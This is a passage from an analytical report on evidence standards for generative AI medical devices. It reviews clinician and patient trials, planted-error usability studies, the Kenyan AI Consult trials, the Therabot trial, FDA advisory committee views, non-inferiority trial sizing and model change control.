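In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources such as search engines and medical references. The model alone had a median of 92%. Researchers had expected doctors with a model to do better than either doctors or models working alone.

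That trial is now mainly of historical interest, and its comparison somewhat favored the model. The researchers had refined the model's prompt in advance, whereas many of the physicians had rarely used a chatbot. The scoring also gave credit for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which is easier for a model because it doesn't tire. But the trial did show that a regulator can't infer how well doctors will perform with a model from how well the model performs alone.

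Training seems to help. LUMS, a Pakistani university, reports a later trial in which 58 physicians took 20 hours of training. Afterwards, those with GPT-4o scored 71% and those without it scored 43%. The comparison group scored far lower than Goh's did, which left more room for improvement. Training can make a good model more useful, but the trial with planted errors shows that trained doctors can still be misled by a bad answer.

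*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a different workflow, in which 70 physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs, point out disagreements and criticize both. The group that read the model's analysis first averaged 85%. The group that wrote down its own answers first averaged 75% before seeing the model's analysis and 82% afterward. The model alone averaged 87%.

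Scores for final diagnoses and next steps were about 9 points higher when the model went first. Yet an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues suggests that this order is worse for catching errors. They gave nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care doctors, a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the doctors' accuracy generally held steady when the tool was wrong, but that they deferred to it much more if they saw its answer before forming their own.

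Both results can be true because deferring to a model that is usually right raises the average score. Everett and colleagues planted no errors that would have shown the harm of deferring when the model is wrong. A company that chose its workflow by average accuracy could therefore pick the one in which clinicians catch the fewest errors.

If the doctor goes first and the model then sees the doctor's answer, the model may repeat parts of it, and the doctor may mistake the repetition for confirmation. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses contained all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and in 3% when the model did. The software can prevent this by running the model before giving it the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has answered.

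### Members of the public using a model

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians for checking a model's answers, and they also have to give it the information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied both problems in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search.

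When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models almost always named a relevant condition. Much of that success disappeared once people were involved:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during a participant's conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
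| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Conversations failed at two points. First, participants often left out facts that the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information, and in seven of those the participant supplied more later. Second, even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

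The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. No group differed significantly from the control group in choosing what to do, and participants overall chose the right course of action 43% of the time. The models alone were right 56% of the time, so the loss from adding users was much smaller than it was for identifying conditions. This comparison is more relevant to a triage product, and it shows that the models were poor at the task even without users.

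The participants were healthy people acting out a script, so they felt no pain or fear and may have taken less care than someone who was really ill. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would surely score higher when tested without users, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help real users.

One of the two failures may be fairly easy to reduce. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. The four versions that interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the fifth, which let the user lead the conversation. But the study scored the chatbot's list against diagnoses that participants later reported. It didn't measure whether participants understood the list or did the right thing,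 which was the other failure in the Oxford study.

### Why a score for the model alone is not enough

The claim for a patient-facing product is that people who use it will make better decisions. Testing the model alone does not measure this, because whoever wrote the test case has already selected and ordered the relevant facts, which is much of the work in medicine. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one for 66.

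A company cannot predict how well people will perform with a model by subtracting a standard allowance for human error from the model's exam score. Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on exam questions about certain conditions with the results of participants who used the models in scenarios involving those conditions, and found little correlation. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

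When a language model played the participant, it identified a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. Such simulated patients are still useful for finding faults in the assistant, but a regulator can't use them to estimate how often real users will leave out the important symptom or ignore the advice.

A model-only score can also be too low. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a partial replication of the ChatGPT Health study, reports that models recognized ketoacidosis in every trial when they could respond in conversation instead of choosing from four lettered options. According to Lenz, the FDA is considering clinical confirmation in addition to benchmarks, partly because it accepts that they may miss problems with user interaction and workflow.

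### A usability study with planted errors

Device applications already routinely include usability testing, and UpDoc's maker did some for its insulin app. Those studies mainly check whether people can operate a device that is working properly. For a language model, a regulator also needs to know what people do when the output is wrong.

To test a version of the triage assistant in which a nurse reviews each recommendation before the user sees it, the company could recruit 100 nurses from the kinds of services that would buy the product, including some who are new to the job and some at the end of a night shift. Each nurse would review 60 cases at the pace the service expects, including four in which the recommendation is wrong.

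The planted errors should be ones the assistant made during earlier testing. Invented errors are likely to be obvious, so nurses would catch more of them than they would in practice. Some cases should contain omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the patient's blood thinner. The nurses should know that the assistant can be wrong, but not how often or where. A higher error rate would make the study cheaper, but a nurse who notices that half of the recommendations are wrong will start checking everything.

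This design yields 400 reviews of wrong recommendations. If nurses caught 90% of the errors, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, and somewhat more because reviews by the same nurse tend to be alike. Chanda and colleagues calculated their resistance rate from 48 decisions, with a confidence interval of 51% to 78%. The company should report both a separate catch rate for severe errors and how often nurses changed a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

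For the version without a nurse, the participants have to resemble the people who will use it, including older people, poor readers and those who learned English late. It would be unethical to give a false recommendation to someone who is actually ill, so planted errors require acted scenarios like the Oxford ones. The researchers should record whether the assistant obtained the key facts, whether its recommendation was right and what the participant decided to do, so the company can see where failures begin. A control group using search engines or a telephone line would show whether the assistant improved on what people do now.

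### Calculating the remaining risk

Let e be the model's error rate and c the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Let r be the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with something wrong. The rate of wrong final decisions is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Proposals for human oversight usually consider only the model errors that physicians miss, and overlook the correct answers that physicians change to wrong ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA alone got 12.5% of answers wrong. Physicians corrected 34% of those errors but changed 10.4% of CORA's correct answers to wrong ones. Missed errors therefore account for 8.3% of all answers, and errors the physicians introduced account for 9.1%. The combined error rate is 17.4%, which is better than the 29.2% for physicians alone but worse than CORA alone, because the physicians introduced more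 errors than they corrected on these questions.

Now suppose that the triage assistant handles 5,000 emergencies a month and recommends too little urgency in 2% of them, and that reviewing nurses wrongly downgrade 1% of its correct recommendations. The nurses' catch rate decides whether the review is worth having (these figures are invented, except that 34% is borrowed from the dermatology study):

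| | Model errors that remain | Errors the nurses add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nurses catch 34% | 66 | 49 | 115 |
| Nurses catch 65% | 35 | 49 | 84 |
| Nurses catch 95% | 5 | 49 | 54 |

Even with a catch rate of 95%, the total is more than ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The company could remove the added errors by letting nurses raise the urgency but never lower it, though this would lead to more unnecessary emergency visits.

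The catch rate may also fall as the model improves, since a nurse who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one. If the model's error rate halved to 1% and the catch rate fell from 65% to 30%, the same number of errors would get through. A company therefore can't assume that a catch rate measured with an older, less accurate model applies to a new one.

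The same formula applies to patients who use the assistant alone, with the patient as the reviewer. Suppose 1,000 people have emergencies and the assistant correctly tells 990 to go to hospital, but 10% of those don't go. Of the ten who get the wrong advice, two go anyway, so 107 people stay at home in total. A model with a tenth as many errors would reduce that number only to about 101. Persuading half of the patients who ignored correct advice would reduce it to about 58, but a more forceful assistant would also be more persuasive when it was wrong. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the tool was right and lowered it by about 21% when the tool was wrong.

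### Who answers for the errors that get through

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools, and the experiments support them. A doctor who sees one output at a time can't work out the product's error rate. If physicians with 20 hours of training follow planted errors, a company has a weak defence in arguing that the doctor should have noticed a mistake.

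The U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed taking review by a qualified person into account, which would count the clinician's work in the developer's favor. Developers can also fairly point out that they don't control how a hospital uses the product. The hospital decides how many recommendations a nurse reviews in an hour, and the nurse may have examined the patient, while the model receives only text. The advisory committee took a middle position, describing responsibility as shared among manufacturers, health systems and clinicians.

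How responsibility is shared may affect how well people check a model's advice. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 physicians in China ten written cases and advice from GPT-5.2. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility were right 60% of the time, the same as a control group that read no such statement. Those who read that they and the AI's developers were equally responsible were right 50% of the time, although that drop could be due to chance. Their confidence was also a much poorer guide to whether they were right. A fourth group, which was reminded of its responsibility when its diagnosis differed from the model's, was right 72% of the time. Each group had only 24 physicians and nobody faced a real lawsuit, so the experiment supports prompting physicians when they disagree with the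 model more than it supports any particular liability rule.

The FDA can decide who has to supply the evidence, although who pays when an injured patient sues is mostly a matter for state law. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device's maker would remain responsible for demonstrating safety and effectiveness even if the foundation model's developer gave the agency confidential information about the model. A maker that relies on clinicians' review to meet its error limit should therefore have to measure the share of errors that clinicians catch and state the test conditions in the labelling. If the nurses in the study reviewed 15 cases an hour, a hospital that assigns its nurses 40 is relying on a level of review that nobody has tested at that pace.

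## What clinical trials have shown and what a new trial would need

In a study with planted errors, real nurses work from written descriptions of patients, so a company still has to try its product on real cases to find out what happens to people who are ill. For this step, clinical confirmation, the FDA's discussion paper describes five methods, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigor and patient exposure. The agency says a device "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", and it asks companies how they should choose among the five.

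### Five forms of clinical confirmation

| Form | What the company does | What it can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Runs the device on stored data from real patients | How the device copes with real wording, gaps and case mix | Whether anyone would have acted on the output |
| Shadow deployment | Runs the device on live cases and hides the outputs from those giving care | How fast and reliable it is in service, and how often it disagrees with staff | Whether staff would have listened to it |
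| Standardized patient interactions | Has trained actors talk to the device | How it handles whole conversations, including emergencies | How real patients would describe their illness |
| Clinician adjudication | Has clinicians judge real cases, sometimes without knowing who or what produced the answer | How good the advice is when there is no single right answer | Whether better-rated advice makes patients healthier |
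| Prospective study | Has patients or clinicians use the device in actual care | How it changes decisions and health | How often it causes harms too rare for the number of people enrolled |

The two cheapest forms, testing on stored data and shadow deployment, work poorly for a device that holds a conversation. Stored chats from a nurse advice line would give the triage assistant each patient's opening message, but not necessarily answers to the questions it would ask. Shadow deployment has the same problem because the nurse asks the questions and the hidden assistant can only read the conversation. Both forms are much better suited to a product that comments on a clinician's finished notes.

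Tests with trained actors are the first type in which the assistant leads the conversation. Actors can play the same heart attack 40 times without endangering anyone, and nurses can take the same test. Google used actors to test AMIE, its experimental diagnostic chatbot. They presented 159 scenarios by text chat to AMIE and to primary care doctors, and specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality. Text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, because few of them usually work that way.

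Google has since tried AMIE on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Before an urgent primary care visit, 100 adults described their symptoms to AMIE while a human supervisor watched and could stop the conversation. No supervisor had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved anyone's care. With no stops in 100 conversations, the rule of three also implies that the true rate of conversations needing a stop could still be as high as 3%.

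Clinician adjudication is mainly a way of marking cases, not a source of them, and a company can combine it with any of the other four forms. Lenz considers all five reasonable, with precedents among other types of device. Lenz expects the difficulty to be in sample sizes and statistics. A company also has to decide what it is testing. WSGR report that for some uses the FDA might assess the clinician and the device as a team, as two studies in Kenya did.

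### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no clear drop in treatment failures

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at set points in the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal might warn of an unnecessary antibiotic or missing vital signs. The officer can ignore a yellow signal and has to open and acknowledge a red one, but makes every decision in both cases.

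*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large study. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the researchers analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 visits.

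By these figures, the raters saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better. The rate was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed within eight days. Only 38.5% of patients had follow-up data, so even that comparison is uncertain.

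The raters also saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% when GPT-4.1 rated the visits, compared with 13% when doctors rated them. GPT-4.1 and the model inside AI Consult both come from OpenAI, so the FDA's independence condition would exclude this kind of judge.

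Penda ran the tool in shadow mode for officers in the comparison group, hiding its output from them but counting the red signals they would have received. This showed that in the first month, officers who could see the signals left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda responded by arranging coaching from colleagues and telling each officer how they ranked against the others. The tool's effect then grew, so the published error reductions reflect both the tool and the coaching.

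*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized trial that followed, which measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda facilities to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the assignment called each patient on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who did not know the assignment confirmed each failure.

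Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for facility and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI Consult group and 9% of the other group.

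The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. That was optimistic for a tool that had reduced rated errors by about 15%. The team would have needed about 95,000 patients to detect a 15% fall in treatment failures, from 2.0% to 1.7%, with the same power and allowance for clustering. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit but provides little evidence about a modest one.

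Two features of the trial may also have hidden a benefit. Penda did not offer extra encouragement to follow the tool's advice this time, and in a sample of 1,000 red alerts, officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5%. Independent doctors thought that the advice was mostly or definitely safe in 92% of those alerts, and that officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified 72% of the time. The trial also began four days after the end of an earlier rollout, in which officers had learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the comparison group had already learned this.

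A two-week follow-up also misses slower benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer, with AI Consult checking her work, referred an infant to a specialist after hearing a whoosh through her stethoscope. The specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," the clinical officer said. If she had sent the infant home, he might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

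In the AI Consult group, 14 patients were hospitalized or died, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but they also caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no preset test for showing that safety was equivalent. A regulator should rely on that caution rather than on the summary.

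### How few trials have measured patient outcomes

The Penda trial is unusual because it followed patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, published between January 2022 and September 2025, with help from language models. Most used simulated scenarios (1,857) or exam-style tasks (1,704). Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those (0.4% of all the evaluations) were prospective randomized trials. Fewer than 19 may have measured patients' health, because a randomized trial can instead measure diagnostic scores or time spent on paperwork.

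Evidence is similarly limited in mental health, where people already use chatbots heavily. *It’s Not Only Attention We Need*, a systematic review, covers 55 papers, of which four assessed effects on treatment and only two included diagnosed patients. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* cites a separate review of 60 ChatGPT studies, three of which were controlled trials.

Regulators have rarely asked for outcome trials of predictive models either. According to epocrates, Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 cleared AI devices in a 2026 paper and found that three had been tested on patient outcomes. Requiring an outcome trial for every language model would therefore set a standard that almost no authorized AI device has met.

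Whether a regulator should demand a new trial depends on what other evidence links the device's output to a benefit. For IDx-DR, older research on early treatment supplied that link. The triage assistant is in a similar position, since it's already known that people with heart attacks should go to hospital. Its maker has to show that the advice is right and that people follow it. With a therapy chatbot, the conversation is the treatment, and accuracy on test questions can't show that it relieves depression.

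### Therabot and its waitlist

The best-known trial of such a treatment tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. About half could use Therabot immediately, with daily prompts for the first four weeks, and the rest went on a waitlist. Follow-up lasted eight weeks.

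According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), symptoms fell by 51% on average among Therabot users diagnosed with depression. But by week eight, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waitlist group, so people on the waitlist improved a little over half as much without the chatbot. The 3.7-point difference would still be a worthwhile effect if Therabot caused all of it.

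Comparison with a waitlist can't establish that the chatbot's replies themselves improve mood. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, and so do worse than they otherwise would. The Therabot group also got daily prompts and the hope that comes with starting a treatment, either of which can improve mood regardless of what the chatbot writes.

Other trials have used comparators that answer more specific questions:

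- **Another treatment.** ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students had 12 weeks of conversational AI, face-to-face group therapy or a waitlist. Anxiety scores at 12 weeks were lower with the AI than with group therapy, and the researchers reassessed the students three months later.
- **The same product without the language model.** *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* reports a double-blind trial of two versions of the chatbot Woebot, one generative and one based on fixed rules. The 160 participants used it for only two weeks, which is too short to judge a treatment for depression, but any difference between the groups could be put down to the generative part.
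- **What people already use.** Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. With about 60 people in each group, a pilot like this could easily miss a small difference between the two chatbots.

For authorization, the comparison with another treatment is the most informative because doctors can use it to decide whether to prescribe the device instead of something else. The student trial has the strongest design of these trials, but students with psychological distress are much easier to treat than adults with major depression, and group sessions differ from individual therapy.

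### The advisory committee's five therapy devices

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its advisory committee about the evidence needed for such products. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Pamela Scott of the FDA noted that existing rules for non-AI digital therapies already require well-controlled clinical trials, so requiring a trial would not be new for this kind of product.

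The agency asked the committee to imagine a patient with major depression, increasing stress and bouts of tearfulness who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a device built on a language model that imitates a conversation with a therapist, for the patient to use alone at home. Its label covers adults aged 22 and over with major depression who are not in therapy.

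Committee members saw benefits, including earlier access to therapy, particularly in rural areas, and closer tracking of symptoms. They also worried that the device could miss signs of danger, give made-up or unsafe advice, or make users dependent on it. They wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, partly to look for physical causes such as a metabolic disorder, and to agree on a plan in case symptoms got worse. The device might include a single button that connects the user to emergency help.

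The committee asked for trials with a stronger comparator than a waitlist and as few exclusions as possible, so that participants resemble the patients who would get the device. It wanted trials to measure outcomes such as how well people function in daily life, in addition to scores on the PHQ-9, the standard nine-item depression questionnaire. It also asked for the false-negative rate for safety events, meaning how often the device fails to detect that a person is in danger. Testing would begin under clinicians' supervision, which would loosen in steps.

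The FDA then changed the device to see how the answers would change:

| Version | The committee's view of the risk | Evidence it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Over the counter, for people with a diagnosis of depression | Significantly higher than on prescription, and thinkable only for mild cases | Results as good as under supervision, a check on the diagnosis, long-term safety data |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression without a clinician | Substantially greater again | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, proof that it can rule out other illnesses, extensive randomized trials |
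| The same, for several conditions related to sadness | The highest of all | A very high bar, including validated biological or behavioural markers and long-term research |
| On prescription, for people of 21 and under | Substantially greater than for adults | Large, well-controlled trials with child specialists, and a design suited to each age group |

The steps between the versions follow from what the clinician was doing. In the prescription version, the clinician has already established that the patient is depressed, doesn't have a thyroid disorder and isn't about to attempt suicide. Nobody reliably makes these checks when the device is sold over the counter, and a trial in which clinicians had screened every participant wouldn't show whether the device can. The committee strongly disliked the idea of any over-the-counter or autonomous version for young people.

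According to the FDA's 24-hour summary of the meeting, the committee also wanted the over-the-counter versions tested in high-quality trials by independent investigators "over a substantial duration of time". It thought the autonomous device might have to perform as well as one with human involvement.

Speakers at the committee disagreed about how strict to be. Diana Zuckerman, of a research centre that often criticizes the FDA, argued for mandatory randomized trials and against the 510(k) route. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who has run many trials of digital therapies, wanted a separate trial for any new therapeutic technique that emerges from the model. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, warned against approving devices one diagnosis at a time, since patients often have several conditions at once. He is right about patients, but their multiple conditions make a trial harder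 to design. According to Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025), the FDA was asking how to choose an endpoint for a device that treats more than one condition.

### Would Therabot's trial satisfy the committee?

Therabot's trial is a promising first step but falls well short of what an application would need, judging by the committee's requests. It compared the chatbot with a waitlist, the kind of control that members objected to, and Heinz and colleagues acknowledge this weakness by calling for an active control. Jacobson and Michael Heinz started building the chatbot in 2019 and then led its trial, so the investigators were not independent. Eight weeks is also short for a depression trial, because depression often returns after months of remission.

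The trial did follow the committee's advice to start under supervision. Jacobson told the meeting that staff read every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, and that a separate classifier looked for signs of crisis. This was the right way to protect participants, but the results apply only to a chatbot supervised by clinical staff, and the hypothetical patient would use the device alone at home. To test unsupervised use, researchers would have to measure how many of the crises found by staff the classifier also detected, and then withdraw the staff gradually.

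The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about the danger that worried the committee most. Even if none of the 106 people assigned to Therabot had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could have been as high as 2.8%. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies, and Heinz could not say whether it would ever reach the market (Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026)).

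### A non-inferiority trial for the triage assistant

Showing that a device performs as well as another device or a person requires a *non-inferiority* trial. Researchers decide in advance how much worse the new option could be and still be acceptable, an amount called the margin. The new option passes if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any result worse than the margin. Finding no significant difference in an ordinary trial doesn't show that two options are equal, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

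The triage assistant's maker could randomly assign adults who contact a nurse advice line to either the assistant or a nurse. Two weeks later, clinicians who don't know which gave the advice would review the case and its outcome and decide whether the recommended urgency was right given what the caller could have reported at the time. A caller with chest pain whom the assistant sent to hospital would count as correctly advised even if the cause turned out to be a strained muscle.

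If both groups are expected to have the same rate p, and the margin is d, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

The z values come from the normal distribution. z₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing an assistant that is worse than the nurses by the full margin, and z₂ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of passing an assistant that is as good as the nurses. The square of their sum is about 10.5.

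Suppose nurses and the assistant are both right 90% of the time and the margin is 5 percentage points. Then each group needs n = 10.5 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 757 people. A company could recruit that many in a few weeks on a busy advice line.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two are equally accurate. If the assistant's true accuracy were 89%, the trial would need about 1,230 people per group for the same chance of passing, and if it were 91%, about 500. If nurses review the assistant's advice, the company would have to randomize nurses instead of callers, because a nurse could use what she learned from the assistant with callers in the other group. The Penda trial's allowances for clustering and for 10% of patients dropping out would raise the number per group from 757 to about 1,260.

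Follow-up deserves as much attention as recruitment. Agweyu and colleagues lost touch with fewer than 1% of their patients because research assistants kept calling. If the company relied on routine calls, which reached 38.5% of people in the earlier Penda study, patients in intensive care would be among the least likely to answer.

### What the margin allows

With a margin of 5 points, an assistant could pass even if it were worse than the nurses, giving up to 50 more wrong recommendations per 1,000 callers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people get in return, such as advice at three in the morning without an hour's wait. This is a value judgement, and the company should not make it alone or after seeing the data.

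The analysis also has to be fixed in advance, because a company free to choose one after the trial would choose one that its product passes. The Penda trial shows how this choice can change the result. Agweyu and colleagues did not set a margin, but suppose they had allowed up to 5 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult. AI Consult would pass on their adjusted analysis, which puts the effect between 13 fewer and 1 more failure per 1,000, but fail on a simple comparison of the raw rates, which gives an upper limit of about 7 more per 1,000.

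Margins can also add up. If nurses are right 90% of the time and a first assistant is authorized at 85%, a second assistant that has to be within 5 points of the first could be right only 80% of the time. The 510(k) route creates this risk because it compares each device with an earlier one. Every new triage device should therefore also have to meet a fixed human standard.

Low uptake is a bigger danger in a non-inferiority trial than in an ordinary one. When the officers in Kenya ignored AI Consult, they made it harder to show a benefit. In a trial meant to show that a tool does no harm, ignoring the tool makes success more likely, because two groups that both rely on their own judgement will have similar results. If most callers ignored the assistant and phoned a nurse anyway, the trial would mainly compare nurses' care in both groups and provide little evidence about the assistant. The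 company should therefore report how often people followed the advice and analyse the results of those who did separately.

The overall share of correct recommendations can also hide errors on emergencies, as it does in benchmark tests. If 5% of callers have an emergency, a group of 757 would include about 38 emergencies. Suppose the nurses underestimated the urgency of two in their group and the assistant underestimated eight in its group. The overall share of correct recommendations would differ by less than one percentage point, and the assistant would probably pass despite making four times as many dangerous errors. To include 757 emergencies per group, a trial would need about 15,000 callers in each group at that rate, or about 5,000 on a night line where 15% of calls are emergencies.

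### Rare harms

Correct advice is a stand-in for what patients care about, which is not dying or losing part of the heart muscle because they stayed at home. Trials that measure such outcomes directly are far larger, because the margin has to shrink along with the rate. A margin of 5 points would be absurd for a harm that affects 1% of people. Half a point is more sensible, although it would still let serious harm rise by half. The same formula gives:

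| Outcome | Expected rate in both groups | Margin | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 90% | 5 points | 757 |
| Serious harm | 1% | 0.5 points | About 8,300 |
| Serious harm | 0.1% | 0.05 points | About 84,000 |
| Serious harm | 0.01% | 0.005 points | About 840,000 |

If the margin stays at half the expected rate, a harm that is ten times rarer requires a trial ten times larger. A trial with 8,300 people per group is feasible, since Penda enrolled more than half as many people in under three months. One with 84,000 per group would be among the largest trials ever run in medicine, and the company would probably have replaced the model before the trial ended. Penda's researchers decided not to extend their trial after simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

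A regulator therefore can't reasonably demand a trial that rules out rare harms before it authorizes a device, but it can ask for separate pieces of evidence that a company is able to collect. The 3,000 test emergencies give a limit on how often the assistant misses a clear emergency, without putting anyone at risk. A trial with 757 emergencies per group would show whether people with real symptoms get the right advice from the assistant and act on it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, recommends running such trials in several centres under ordinary working conditions, registering the plan beforehand, and reporting the same core set of safety measures in every trial. Common measures would let a regulator pool trials that are individually too small.

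A set of test cases or a two-week trial will not reveal rare harms that depend on how people behave over months, such as when a patient stops seeing doctors because the assistant has always been reassuring. Only monitoring after authorization covers enough people for long enough to find these harms.

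## Keeping evidence valid when the model changes

A trial of the triage assistant would take months, and the model behind it might be replaced before follow-up ends. The results would then describe a product no longer in use. Makers of predictive software also have this problem, but they usually decide when their model changes, while a company that uses another company's foundation model often has no control over the timing.

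### What the evidence describes

Test results apply to one configuration of a product. The configuration includes the version of the foundation model, the company's standing instructions, the documents the product can retrieve, the filters, settings such as temperature, and the screens the patient sees.

A change to any of these parts can alter the advice. Suppose the assistant retrieves a hospital's guidance on head injuries, and the hospital moves its warning about blood thinners to a separate page. The assistant then stops asking about blood thinners, even though the model, instructions and settings have not changed since authorization. The company should therefore save the version of every component with each conversation. Otherwise, it may not be able to tell which configuration gave a patient bad advice.

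Forbidding changes to the product would not keep the evidence valid. If doctors revise the treatment of a condition, an unchanged product that still retrieves the old guideline will give wrong answers.

### Locked and changing models

A language model that samples its words is not locked in the FDA's sense, but its parameters and configuration can still stay fixed, which is what matters for change control.

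An unlocked model, also called a continual-learning model, has a defined process for changing its own behaviour as new data arrives. If the triage assistant learned from users' ratings, and users rated reassuring replies higher, it could become a little more reassuring every week, and any test results would soon be out of date.

The FDA said in its November 2024 briefing that it had not yet authorized any unlocked AI device. This is probably still true of generative devices. The only possible exception is UpDoc, whose public file doesn't show whether its model is locked. It is harder to tell for predictive devices, because the FDA's public list doesn't record which models are locked.

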